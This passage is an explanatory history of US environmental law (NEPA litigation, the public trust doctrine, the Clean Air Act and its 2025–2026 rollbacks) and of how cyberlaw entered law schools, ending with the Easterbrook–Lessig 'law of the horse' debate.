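Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, sued along with the Sierra Club and other national groups. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, had also taken an interest in the public trust doctrine. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected all four parts of the commission's rules. Wright held that NEPA's goals left agencies some discretion, but its procedures "establish a strict standard of compliance." Agencies had to weigh environmental costs against other considerations in each case, and courts could force them to do so.

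The D.C. Circuit held that the commission had to raise environmental questions itself at every important stage, rather than wait for objections "like an umpire." The court also said that an orderly transition to the new law had to move "faster than a funeral procession." The commission had to consider changing or halting plants while they were still under construction, when changes were affordable. A certificate that a plant met water quality standards set only a minimum, and the commission could still demand more.

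The last point was the most doubtful. The *Environmental Law Reporter*, the new field's own news service, welcomed the ruling in *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) but called this part of the argument "rather strained." Jackson and Muskie had both told the Senate that a certificate would excuse an agency from further review of water quality. The judges called this legislative history meager and relied on the words of the act, which they considered plain but the *Reporter* found ambiguous. Congress largely reversed this part of the decision in the water pollution act of 1972.

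The rest survived and applied to every federal agency. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, the Atomic Energy Commission had until recently studied only the radiation from its plants. It now had to consider the plants' other effects too. Dreyfus and Ingram mention an early impact statement of eight typewritten pages for a road to Alaska's North Slope, and a three-page one on dredging in the Great Lakes. By 1976 agencies commonly produced statements of several volumes. Dreyfus and Ingram thought this had gone too far, because lawsuits delayed decisions and agencies used their best people to defend projects they could no longer change.

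Litigators and judges had given NEPA lawyers a doctrine of their own, built on a clause that a scholar had suggested. The doctrine's limits were clear from the start. Wright acknowledged that the act might not require any particular result, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) that an agency may approve a harmful project once it has properly studied the harm.

### Sax and the public trust

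Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wanted courts to do more than check an agency's paperwork. In *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*, Sax (1970) observed that citizens had begun several dozen suits against government agencies while he was writing the article. He proposed basing such suits on an old rule that the state holds certain land in trust for the public. The Supreme Court had applied this rule in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), when it let Illinois take back a large part of Chicago's harbor that its legislature had given to a railroad. Sax argued that judges should be suspicious whenever government gives up a widely shared resource for the benefit of a few, because those few have good reason to lobby while each member of the public loses too little to organize.

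Sax's article influenced a lawsuit over Mono Lake, east of Yosemite. Los Angeles had taken water from the streams that feed the lake since 1941, and the lake had fallen by more than 40 feet. Mono Basin Research's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake* reports that Tim Such, a Berkeley student influenced by the article, was the first to suggest using the doctrine in court. The law firm on the case found it the strongest available theory, and the National Audubon Society and the Mono Lake Committee sued in 1979.

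They won in the California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983). Los Angeles held valid state permits for the water, and western water law had normally treated such rights as secure, but the court ruled that they remained subject to the public trust. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1983), the state water board had both the power and the duty to reconsider what Los Angeles was taking. Law professor Harrison Dunning considered the decision less radical than it looked, and in *The Mono Lake Decision* (1983) he called it a logical extension of the protection that the doctrine already gave to land.

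The ruling required the board to protect the lake where feasible and to consider the city's need for water, but it did not specify how much water to leave in the streams. The board set a target level for the lake only in 1994, after further lawsuits that relied partly on state statutes protecting fish. Three decades later, the lake was still well below the target.

Mono Lake is nonetheless good evidence of scholarly influence, because the court cited Sax and each step from his article to the judgment is known. In *Democracy, Distrust, and the Public Trust*, Araiza (1997) attributes the doctrine's revival directly to Sax's article. The article is unlikely to have shaped NEPA, though some of Sax's admirers have credited it with doing so, because it appeared in the same month that Nixon signed the act.

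Richard Lazarus, who argued for the federal government in the Mono Lake case, became the best-known skeptic of the public trust doctrine. In a 1986 article, he argued that new statutes were making the doctrine unnecessary. He also warned that it encouraged absolute ideas about property and relied too much on judges continuing to favor environmental protection. Sax recommended him for tenure in a letter that called the article first-rate and its conclusion "utterly wrong." Lazarus (2015), in *Judicial Missteps, Legislative Dysfunction, and the Public Trust Doctrine*, concedes part of the argument. He had not expected Congress to stop passing environmental laws, or the Supreme Court to strengthen landowners' claims to compensation for regulation, which the doctrine helps governments defend against. But he still doubts that judges will use the doctrine to control climate change, and so far federal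 courts have not. In *Juliana v. United States*, young people argued, among other claims, that the government held the atmosphere in trust for them. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to revive it.

### A statute written by a professor

In 1969 a conservation group in western Michigan asked Sax to draft a bill, which the state passed the next year as the Michigan Environmental Protection Act. It allowed anyone to sue anyone, including a state agency, to protect air, water and other natural resources from pollution or destruction. Plaintiffs did not have to show any injury of their own. Once they had shown likely harm to those resources, the defendant had to disprove it or show that no feasible and prudent alternative existed.

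Opponents predicted a flood of lawsuits. Sax followed the cases in two studies, with Roger Conner in 1972 and with Joseph DiMento in *Environmental Citizen Suits* (1974). They found dozens of suits in the first three years, a manageable number for a large industrial state. Both private citizens and public bodies used the act. Because Sax wrote the act, his studies of it need some caution, but counting lawsuits leaves little room for bias. The counts show that people used the act, but not whether it made Michigan cleaner.

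The act contained no pollution limits, so judges had to decide how much harm was too much. The Michigan Supreme Court accepted the task in *Ray v. Mason County Drain Commissioner* (1975), saying that the legislature had left the courts to develop "a common law of environmental quality." Several other states, including Minnesota and Connecticut, passed similar laws. Senators Philip Hart and George McGovern introduced a national version in Congress, but it failed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let citizens sue polluters, but mainly to enforce limits that regulators had already set. Congress thus left out the more original part of Sax's plan, which was to let judges write the standards.

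### Stone's trees and the Mineral King dissent

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Christopher Stone of the University of Southern California proposed a bolder solution to the problem of standing, which was to give legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. Courts already heard cases brought on behalf of corporations, infants and people unable to manage their own affairs. Similarly, a court could appoint a conservation group as guardian of a river. The guardian could sue in the river's name, the judge would consider the harm to the river as well as to its users, and any damages would go toward restoring it.

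Stone wrote the article quickly to influence a case that was on its way to the Supreme Court. The Sierra Club had sued to stop Disney's planned ski resort at Mineral King, in the Sierra Nevada, and an appeals court had found that the club had no standing. Stone knew that Justice William O. Douglas had agreed to write a preface for an upcoming issue of the *Southern California Law Review*, and he arranged for his article to appear in that issue so that Douglas would see it.

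Douglas cited the article at the start of his dissent in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) and argued that the suit should be in the name of Mineral King itself. No other justice joined his opinion. The Court ruled four to three against the club, which had deliberately not claimed that its members used the valley. The majority agreed that damage to scenery or wildlife could count as an injury, but said that plaintiffs must be among the people injured. An organization's long interest in the subject was not enough, although *Scenic Hudson* had accepted such an interest as one ground for standing.

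In practice, the majority's rule was easy to satisfy. The Sierra Club amended its complaint to mention members who hiked at Mineral King, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978. Standing became harder to establish in the early 1990s, when the Court rejected plaintiffs who could not say exactly which land they used or when they would return to it. Lazarus notes that later decisions were more generous, including *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which let a state sue over climate change. Standing in all of these cases depended on injury to people, states or organizations. Stone's article is among the most famous in environmental law, but federal courts have never adopted its proposal.

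### Who wrote the Clean Air Act, and who wanted it

Professors had less to do with the big pollution statutes. Leon Billings was the first staff director of Senator Muskie's environment subcommittee, and Thomas Jorling was its senior Republican lawyer. *Origins of Environmental Law*, a Columbia University page about a course the two taught in 2014, credits Billings with primary responsibility for the Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act amendments of the late 1960s and 1970s, and names Jorling as the key Republican staff member in drafting most of the laws of that period. The page promotes Columbia's own teachers and is probably generous to them, but both men held posts where such bills were written. Billings had been a lobbyist and Jorling a government lawyer, so neither came from the new journals and law school courses, most of which did not exist when work on the 1970 act began.

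The Senate passed that act unanimously. It required the federal government to set national air quality standards and carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within a few years, although carmakers did not yet know how.

Such a law is hard to explain if well-organized interests usually win, because environmentalists were numerous but poorly organized, while the industries facing regulation had money and lobbyists. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, argues that some industries had wanted federal regulation. California had started to control car emissions in the early 1960s, and other states were considering their own rules. Carmakers might have had to build different cars for different states, so they came to support a federal law in 1965 and pressed for preemption in 1967. The soft-coal industry,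 threatened by city limits on sulfur in fuel, also sought milder federal rules.

Congress gave the carmakers most of what they wanted by barring states other than California from setting their own emission standards for new cars. Engel explains in *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* that the other states may adopt California's standards or remain under the federal ones. The industry therefore had to meet two sets of standards instead of fifty.

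Elliott and colleagues attribute the 1970 act to presidential politics. Industry's fear of state law does not explain it, because carmakers fought the act. Muskie was a leading candidate to run against Nixon in 1972, and both men wanted to be known as the defender of clean air. Each had to propose something tougher than the other or lose the credit, so the law ended up stricter than either would probably have chosen alone. Activists also had some effect. In May 1970 a study group organized by Ralph Nader, who had attended Airlie House, published a book accusing Muskie of being too soft on polluters, and Muskie's next bill was much tougher.

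*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) explains federalization by competition among states. On this theory, heavily developed states were already moving to control their air pollution, and they gained an advantage over less developed states by imposing minimum standards nationwide. The theory is compatible with the earlier one, since states and companies may both have wanted uniform rules for selfish reasons. Legal scholars play little part in either account. Lawyers in the new field had more influence after enactment, when they sued to make agencies carry out the statutes.

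### Few major statutes after 1990

Federal environmental law expanded quickly until 1980. The ABA Journal's *1975-1984* describes how the discovery of chemical waste buried under Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, led to the Superfund law, which makes the companies responsible for polluted sites pay to clean them up. The Reagan administration then cut the Environmental Protection Agency's budget and staff, but public support for environmental protection was strong enough to force out the officials in charge of the cuts. Congress kept strengthening the main statutes through the 1980s and amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The chapter titles in *The Making of Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 2004) describe the same course as building a road in the 1970s, expanding it in the 1980s and maintaining it in the 1990s.

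Lazarus later judged that Congress virtually collapsed as an environmental lawmaker after 1990. The ABA Journal attributes this to growing partisanship and opposition from business and conservative politicians. The most important attempt at a climate law passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate, as Ruhl and Salzman note. Tarlock (2010), in *Environmental Law*, found that the statutes of 1969 to 1980 were still the core of the field and that the country had only partly met their goals.

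In *Environmental Law Outside the Canon*, Aagaard (2014) proposed that lawmakers get around the deadlock by adding environmental provisions to programs with other main purposes, where they might attract less opposition, instead of waiting for another Clean Air Act. Congress has since done something similar. It passed one conventional statute in 2016, a reform of chemical regulation, but its largest climate measure was the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a tax and spending law that subsidized clean energy. This approach also proved fragile, as a new Congress used another tax and spending law in July 2025 to end many of the subsidies early.

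### The retreats of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the Supreme Court sharply reduced judges' role under NEPA in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit, which had decided *Calvert Cliffs*, still found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling the line would encourage or the pollution from refining the oil elsewhere.

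All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that courts must give agencies substantial deference on what an impact statement covers and how much detail it contains. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, even if its own decision makes them more likely. Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock." The other three justices agreed on a narrower ground, that the board had no authority to reject a railway because of what its customers would ship. Agencies must still prepare impact statements, and people may still sue over them, but *Seven County* greatly reduces the close supervision that Wright had demanded.

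Meanwhile, the executive branch was repealing the rules on how agencies should comply with NEPA. Congress had never clearly given the Council on Environmental Quality power to issue binding regulations under the act. President Nixon asked the council for guidelines, and President Carter made its rules binding by executive order in 1977. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. The council withdrew its regulations that spring and made the repeal final in January 2026, leaving each agency to write its own procedures.

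California's exception under the Clean Air Act has also come under attack. In June 2025 Congress and the president canceled federal permission for three of the state's vehicle rules, including one that would have phased out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. California and ten other states sued, arguing that Congress had misused a procedure meant for overturning federal regulations.

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the emission limits for cars and trucks that depended on it. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. The agency mainly argues that the Clean Air Act never authorized it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. If the courts accept that argument, a later administration could not restore the limits unless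 Congress passed a new statute.

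## How cyberlaw entered the law schools

American law schools taught two kinds of courses about computers in the 1980s. *Teaching Cyberlaw* (Goldman, 2008) reports that "Computer Law" covered the law that applied to computers, while "Computers and the Law" taught students to use computers in legal practice. Courses on the law of networked communication followed in the early 1990s. Eric Goldman, a professor at Santa Clara University who had taught cyberlaw since the 1995–96 academic year, found it hard to say which course came first.

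### Computer law and the fight over software

In the early 1990s, "tech law" meant intellectual property, Shaw (2020) writes in a feature on Berkeley's law school. The field's first big dispute was over how much of a computer program copyright protected.

Peter Menell, later a founder of Berkeley's technology law center, came to this question as a graduate student who could not afford an IBM personal computer. Menell (2025) recalls in *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* that the machine cost $3,000, although other companies made its main components and sold them for less than half that price. IBM could charge that much because of a chip called the BIOS, which handled communication between the computer's parts. Companies wrote their software to work with that chip, so a competitor's machine could run the same software only if it reproduced the chip's functions exactly. Copyright over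 those functions would have helped IBM keep competitors out. In a 1987 article, Menell proposed a separate system of protection for software that would reward programmers without tying customers to one company.

Two years later Milton Wessel, who directed a law and science center at Arizona State University, asked Menell, Dennis Karjala and Pamela Samuelson to convene a conference on software copyright. Wessel called it the LaST Frontier conference, for "law, science and technology", and borrowed the format from meetings at which medical experts agree on advice for doctors. Ten law professors took part. Few of them knew much about computers, so they began with tutorials on programming, the computer industry and its economics. The three conveners drafted a report overnight, and the group revised it the next day. They largely agreed on how copyright should apply to software, but not on whether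 Congress should change the law.

The report appeared in *Jurimetrics*, a journal that was already 30 years old. It began in 1959 as *Modern Uses of Logic in Law*, according to the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law at Arizona State. Computer law thus had courses, journals and a group of scholars who knew one another before cyberlaw had a name.

### The first courses

Goldman, a participant in the field, estimates that a few schools taught the law of computer networks in 1993–94, perhaps half a dozen the next year, and about two dozen in 1995–96. Later figures come from surveys. In 1999, 34 of the 69 schools that answered a survey on intellectual property teaching offered some kind of cyberlaw course. In 2004–05, 106 law schools listed an internet law course on their websites. Cyberlaw took about six years, from 1993 to 1999, to reach half of the schools surveyed. Environmental law spread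 faster, if Hines was right that almost every reputable school taught it within six years.

The early courses varied widely. Schlachter (1996), in *1996 Cyberspace Law Class Syllabus*, describes a Tuesday evening class at the University of San Francisco that required no online experience. Schlachter (Goldman's earlier surname) told students that a background in intellectual property or free speech law would help. The Berkman Center's *The Law of Cyberspace* (1997), a syllabus from the following winter, started with theory. Students read the social theorist Roberto Unger, the economist Ronald Coase, and Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law*, a book on how neighbors settle disputes by custom. They could also read William Gibson's science fiction novel *Neuromancer* "for fun (or fury)".

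The subject soon reached students outside law schools. In *The Law of Cyberspace*, Zittrain and McLaughlin (1999) offered a course to the legal studies program at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. The course covered whether anyone could govern the internet and when a technical solution might work for what looked like a legal problem.

By 2008 Goldman could list eight types of course. Survey courses covered many topics, from defamation and privacy to gambling and spam. Others concentrated on free speech, intellectual property, online business or computer crime. Computer law was still taught as a course on the hardware and software industry, and the remaining two types were clinics and courses on technology in legal practice. Titles also varied, which made courses hard to count. Schools could easily duplicate them, since a dean might not realize that "Cyberlaw" and "IT Law" covered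 much the same material. In *Cyberspace Law (Law 5793)*, Goldman (2002) discouraged students at Santa Clara from combining the class with either Internet Law or E-Commerce Law, and listed three more courses that partly overlapped with it.

The material also changed quickly. Goldman replaced a third to a half of the readings every year in the 1990s, and by 2008 nothing remained from the 1996 course. Mark Lemley and three Berkeley colleagues submitted the casebook *Software and Internet Law* in October 1999 for publication the following March. The law changed so much in those months that they launched a website with updates before the book came out. Hines had wanted an environmental casebook in a binder for the same reason. Many cyberlaw teachers compiled their own readings, at first because no casebook existed and later because they preferred to.

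Goldman also had trouble ordering the topics, because they were closely connected. Trespass to chattels, for example, is an old claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property. Companies had begun to use it against spammers and against competitors who copied facts from their websites, so it came up in three parts of Goldman's course. Easterbrook had argued in 1996 that students should learn general subjects instead of specialties like cyberlaw. Goldman thought that a survey of cyberlaw taught students to notice every area of law that a client's problem might involve, a skill that general courses often neglected.

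### Law firms pay for a center at Berkeley

Menell proposed a center for law and technology at Berkeley in 1992 and recommended hiring Robert Merges to help build it. The two founded the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology in 1994. According to Shaw's article, the center marked its 25th anniversary in 2020, which suggests a slightly later start. The center was linked to the Arizona conference through Menell and Samuelson, who had both helped convene the conference. Samuelson became a director of the center after moving to Berkeley in 1996.

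A dozen law firms paid for the center's launch, but their money had run out by 1998, and a new dean told the directors that the center would have to support itself. According to Menell, Samuelson preferred to close it and was planning a technology clinic that she and her spouse would pay for. This is only Menell's side of the story, from an article in which he complains of ostracism by other copyright scholars, including former collaborators.

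Menell spent the next year visiting law firms in San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The internet boom had left them short of technology lawyers, and they were paying recruiters $30,000 for each junior lawyer hired from the East Coast, so a local supply of trained graduates would save them money. Thirty firms agreed to give between $10,000 and $25,000 a year each, or $300,000 to $750,000 in total, without restrictions. Berkeley's center therefore had many smaller donors who were mainly interested in hiring its students, whereas the environmental litigation groups had relied on the Ford Foundation, which had its own views about their boards and leaders.

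The directors also wrote textbooks for the courses they wanted to teach. They published a casebook on intellectual property and new technology in 1997, three years before *Software and Internet Law*. In 1999, *U.S. News & World Report* ranked Berkeley's intellectual property program first in the country.

### Harvard's Berkman Center and its clinic

Harvard's Berkman Center grew out of a seminar. The center's *Timeline* records that law professors Charles Nesson and Arthur Miller first taught it in February 1995, with company executives and government officials among the speakers. In May 1996 Harvard held a large conference on the internet and society, where Bill Gates gave a keynote.

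Some sources date Harvard's Berkman Center to 1997 and others to 1998, because the law school set it up in stages. In February 1997 the school founded the Center for Internet and Society, and the Berkman family agreed to fund it. The school announced the gift on March 4, 1998, according to the date on the Berkman Center's *Lawrence Lessig Named First Berkman Professor* (1998). The center's press release, *Berkman Gift of $5.4 Million to Support Professorship for Entrepreneurial Legal Studies*, explains that the money would pay for a professorship as well as the center, which would now take the family's name. A later Harvard Law School chronology dates the name change to 1997, but the press release is better evidence because the school wrote it at the time.

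That spring the center was already teaching people outside Harvard. Inokon reported in *The Law School Goes High Tech* that Miller's course on privacy in cyberspace was the law school's first class on the internet and was free to students anywhere in the world.

The Cyberlaw Clinic followed in 1999. According to Harvard Law School, it started with a handful of students from Jonathan Zittrain's internet law class and was the first of its kind. Students worked under experienced lawyers, doing free legal work for individuals, small startups and nonprofits. Much of the early work concerned copyright, since the music industry was then fighting the song-sharing service Napster. The clinic later took on more cases about privacy and free speech, and in 2017 it began working on the use of algorithms in the justice system.

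The clinic gave cyberlaw a public-interest side that law firms had little reason to pay for. Catherine Crump, who directs the clinic that Samuelson helped start at Berkeley, told Shaw that 20 years earlier its lawyers "had to fight" for recognition of technology law as a public interest field. Several students from the Berkman Center's early years went on to influential jobs, including Alexander Macgillivray, who became Twitter's general counsel and then a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration.

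The MacArthur Foundation later gave the Berkman Center $4 million for its second decade, a gift the center called its largest from a foundation. In 2016 the lawyer and businessman Michael Klein gave $15 million. The Berkman Klein Center's *Michael R. Klein Supports Future of Cyberspace Exploration and Study* announced that gift and the center's present name.

### Journals that changed their names

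Environmental lawyers had started new journals, but cyberlaw scholars could publish in several that already existed. The Rutgers Computer and Technology Law Journal's *About the Journal* says it was founded in 1969 and claims it is the oldest academic periodical on computer law. According to the Cardiff Index to Legal Abbreviations, it was called the *Rutgers Journal of Computers and the Law* until 1978, when the editors added "Technology" to the title. The Santa Clara High Technology Law Journal dates from 1984, and its *About This Journal* notes that the editors dropped "Computer" from the title with volume 30. Berkeley students began publishing the *High Technology Law Journal* in 1986, renamed it the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 1996, and first published the Berkeley center's annual symposium in 1997.

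One Chicago journal changed its name repeatedly as the subject developed. The UIC Review of Intellectual Property Law's *Issues* traces it to the *Computer/Law Journal* of 1978. After it merged with the *Software Law Journal* in 1993, its title included "Computer & Information Law", and later titles added privacy. In 2019 it merged into the school's intellectual property review.

The internet inspired some new journals. In November 1994, eight law students at the University of Richmond won unanimous faculty approval for the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology*, which would appear only online. They feared nobody would take it seriously, according to the journal's *Letter From the Editor* (1995). They published the first issue on April 10, 1995, before a group at Michigan that had promised an online law journal for late March. Michigan's journal still had not appeared by mid-May, the *Virginian-Pilot*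 (1995) reported.

An international association of practicing lawyers also changed its name to ITechLaw in 2006, partly because computing was merging with other technologies.

### Why cyberlaw became less exciting

When Orin Kerr looked for a law teaching job in the summer of 2000, most law schools felt they needed a cyberlaw scholar, and students were eagerly signing up for the new courses. In an August 2005 post on the legal blog Balkinization, Kerr attributed this enthusiasm partly to the boom in internet stocks and partly to how it felt to use the internet in the late 1990s, when most Americans online were beginners with a dial-up connection. Entering a chat room felt a little like traveling to a new place, and cyberlaw scholars wrote about that place as its visitors saw it. Lessig asked who made its rules and popularized the phrase "code is law", meaning that the programmers who design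 an online space control what people can do there. Many readers expected cyberlaw to become the law of a new virtual world.

As broadband and wireless connections made the internet part of ordinary life, it became harder to think of it as a separate place. Kerr wrote that in 2005 most schools still taught internet law, but usually as a "grab bag" of questions about copyright, free speech, and which courts and laws governed an online dispute. Teachers asked how the internet changed the facts that older rules had assumed. Kerr thought the subject had become less ambitious and more concerned with doctrine.

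This account fits the theoretical syllabus of 1997 better than Goldman's evening class of 1996, which had already directed students toward intellectual property and free speech. Both approaches existed from the start, and the one closer to existing law lasted better. The dot-com crash that began in 2000 may also have reduced interest, since Kerr attributes some of the earlier excitement to the boom.

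Readers who commented on the post disagreed about what would happen next. One reported that Merges had gone through decades of law school catalogs and found that schools first taught new technologies, such as atomic energy, in separate courses, then absorbed them into traditional ones as the issues matured. This report is secondhand, but Goldman noticed the same process three years later, when contracts courses were covering online agreements and torts courses were covering electronic trespass. Another reader thought something would be lost in this process, because copyright, contract, antitrust, telecommunications, privacy and free speech law could all end up governing search engines, and a specialist in one of them might not notice how the others affected the outcome.

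### Privacy, platforms and cybersecurity

Cyberlaw also divided into new specialties. Kerr wrote the 2005 post to introduce a week of posts on computer crime law, which he considered a distinct field, and published a casebook on it the next year. He later joined the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, which reported in its 2019–20 bulletin that it had started with intellectual property, developed equal expertise in privacy, and extended its work to computer crime, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence.

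Law schools have also given more attention to platforms, the companies that host or organize what other people post online. A 2021 course list from Berkeley Law includes Social Media Law. The reading list for *Internet Law* (2020) includes an article on the law of the "platform economy" as assigned reading for the first class, and lists Easterbrook's attack on cyberlaw as optional. In October 2023 Harvard's center opened an Applied Social Media Lab, which The Harvard Crimson (2023) described as the center's second new initiative of the year, after one on artificial intelligence and the legal system.

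The best figures are for privacy. *Privacy Curricula in US Law Schools*, by Richards, Durrie and Honda, reports a survey of law schools for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Neil Richards discussed the results in an IAPP broadcast of the same title (2024). Of the 43 schools that responded, 30 (about 70 percent) had a course devoted to privacy. The true national share is probably lower, because only about a fifth of law schools responded and those with a privacy course had more reason to do so. Faculty interest in privacy is much more common, with at least one professor listing it as an interest at 169 of the 176 schools in the Association of American Law Schools.

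Basic privacy courses have settled into a standard form, probably because teachers follow the leading casebooks. They cover lawsuits over invasions of privacy, constitutional rights, consumer protection, European data protection law, and American statutes for particular industries or kinds of data. Advanced courses follow no common plan. Schools now teach cybersecurity as a subject of its own, and it made up 35 percent of the advanced courses in the survey. Internet law, health privacy and consumer protection together accounted for 12.5 percent. The survey looked only at courses connected with privacy, so these shares do not measure how common internet law is in the curriculum as a whole. Many schools still teach privacy as one part of a broader technology course, which Richards and colleagues think leaves too little time for it.

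Privacy lawyers have complained for years that law schools teach too little privacy law. TeachPrivacy's *An Open Letter to Law School Deans about Privacy Law Education* (2019) called privacy "this century's IP law" and reminded deans that schools had expanded their intellectual property teaching in the 1980s and 1990s, when employers began to want it. An IAPP count found some privacy-related teaching at 97 schools, or 48 percent, but the privacy scholar Daniel Solove objected on TeachPrivacy that many of those schools taught it too irregularly to count. Grande's *Attys, Profs Tell Law Schools To Boost Data Privacy Offerings* (2023) reported another appeal, this one supported by lawyers at several large firms. Employer demand helped finance Berkeley's center, but it has not been enough to make privacy a standard course.

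Legal practice is dividing along similar lines. California certifies lawyers as specialists in certain subjects, and in 2022 its Board of Legal Specialization appointed someone to lead a group that would establish a new specialty. The planned specialty is privacy, cybersecurity and AI, according to a speaker's biography for the California Lawyers Association's *The 49th IP Institute*, held in March 2026.

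## The dispute over the "law of the horse"

In 1996, when cyberlaw courses were still new, Frank Easterbrook told a symposium on cyberspace hosted by the University of Chicago Law School that the subject was just "the law of the horse". Easterbrook was a federal appeals judge who also taught at the school. Lawyers still argue about his talk, partly because it contained several separate claims, and answering one does not answer the others.

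### Where the phrase came from

Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, took the phrase from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of Chicago's law school, who was proud that it offered no course in the law of the horse. Easterbrook traced the phrase back to Karl Llewellyn, citing two 1939 *Harvard Law Review* articles, *Across Sales on Horseback* and *The First Struggle to Unhorse Sales*. Llewellyn, a Columbia professor, coined the term "legal realism" in 1930, as Papke recounts in *How the Cheyenne Indians Wrote Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code*, and then turned to drafting Article 2, which covers sales.

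According to Easterbrook, Llewellyn used "the law of the horse" for rules that suited one-off deals between amateurs, and contrasted them with the rules merchants needed for trading with each other. The Uniform Commercial Code therefore gave merchants a menu of standard terms, one of which would apply unless they chose another. Llewellyn was arguing that a group of transactions deserved separate treatment because the existing rules fitted them badly, whereas Casper and Easterbrook used the same phrase to argue against separate treatment.

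Legal Planet's *The Horse Manifesto* (2015) gives another origin for the phrase, saying it was "apparently" the title of a treatise collecting every case about horses. Easterbrook's version is better supported because he cites particular pages in dated articles. The blog post also reports that people fairly often compare environmental and energy law to the law of the horse, a comparison it describes as a bit unfair.

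Horse lawyers had already raised the question about their own work. *America Singing* (Miller, 1986), a private practitioner's study of custom in the thoroughbred business, began by asking whether a meaningful and identifiable body of American "equine law" existed.

### What Easterbrook claimed

Part of the talk was about teaching. Casper had wanted courses that combined law with another subject only if they could "illuminate the entire law", as law and economics did at Chicago. Easterbrook added that students learn the law of a specialized trade best by studying general rules. He said a student who read every case on people kicked by horses would have a poor grasp of torts. Even a future horse trader would do better to take courses in property, torts and commercial transactions, which cover horses along with "cucumbers, cats, coal, and cribs."

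Easterbrook also argued that lawyers, himself included, are bad at predicting technology. He said that what he knew about cyberspace would be out of date in five years, if not five months, so any attempt to tailor the law to it would be futile.

The law had not yet caught up with the photocopier. Courts still disagreed about when researchers could copy journal articles under fair use, the rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It was hard to know what was owed, so hardly anyone paid the small fees that publishers asked for each copy. Publishers instead charged libraries high subscription prices, more than $2,000 a year for some scientific and medical journals. One finance journal cost $750 whether the subscriber was an investment bank or a law school, and Chicago's law school had just dropped it. Easterbrook saw little chance that lawmakers who had failed with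 photocopiers would do better with computers.

Most of the talk, however, was about what lawmakers should do. Easterbrook's general answer was very little, because people could make their own arrangements if the law helped them to bargain. He had three kinds of help in mind:

- Clear rules. Congress should settle whether sending a work over a network counted as distributing it, and should give that right to authors. An author who preferred free distribution could simply allow it, but if the law canceled the right, readers and authors would find it very hard to bargain their way back to a system of fees.
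- New property rights. Domain names went to whoever registered them first, and satirists had taken clinton96.org and dole96.org. Easterbrook wanted ownership rules closer to those for trademarks, perhaps with auctions.
- Ways to bargain. A standards body could write, say, twenty sets of permission and payment terms. Each file would carry its own terms, and the computers at either end would negotiate and pay automatically.

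De Conca (2025), in *The Law of the European Horse*, finds this advice inconsistent with the warning about prediction. Lawmakers cannot tell which rules computers have made unclear unless somebody studies how technology affects the law, which is what cyberlaw scholars were proposing. De Conca also calls Easterbrook's technical suggestions outdated and "at best, naive". That is too harsh on the last suggestion, because Creative Commons, founded by Easterbrook's best-known critic, Lawrence Lessig, later offered authors a menu of standard copyright licenses that software can read, although without the automatic payments. Easterbrook's forecast about China was much worse. He expected China to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the rest of the network, but it built extensive controls on what its people could see.

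### Lessig's four regulators

Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague at Chicago, was in the audience. In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), he recalls an awkward silence, some polite applause, and a student who whispered that he had never heard of the law of the horse. Lessig accepted there that a law school course should illuminate the entire law and argued that cyberlaw could do so. He did not make the same claim for other specialties, writing, "I am not defending the law of the horse."

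Lessig's argument begins with the theory that four things control what people do: legal punishment, other people's disapproval, prices, and architecture, his term for the features of the world around us that make an act difficult or impossible. A government that wants less smoking can pass a law against it or use the law to change any of the other three.

| Regulator | How it constrains people | Example online | How government could use it to reduce smoking |
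|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Threat of official punishment | Copyright and defamation law | Ban smoking |
| Social norms | Disapproval from a community | Members of a knitting newsgroup attack someone who posts about politics | Pay for advertisements against smoking |
| Markets | Price | Charges for access to a site | Tax cigarettes |
| Architecture | Physical or technical limits | A site that requires a password | Make manufacturers reduce the nicotine |

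Law and norms mostly work by threatening consequences after the act, whereas a brick wall stops people as they try to walk through it. Lessig's central claim is that software and hardware, which he calls code, are the architecture of the internet. Many people in the 1990s believed that governments could not regulate the internet because users were anonymous and spread over many countries. Lessig replied that these were features of a particular design, which programmers could change and governments could make them change.

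### Children, privacy and the browser

Lessig's first example was children's access to sexual material. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website operator could not, because every request for a page looked the same. Congress passed laws to address this in 1996 and 1998. By the time Lessig was writing, the Supreme Court had struck down part of the first and a federal court had temporarily blocked the second. He thought that the first covered too much speech and that the second put the burden on adults.

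His alternative was a law about browsers, which would work as follows:

1. Browser makers would have to include a "kids mode", which parents could turn on and protect with a password.
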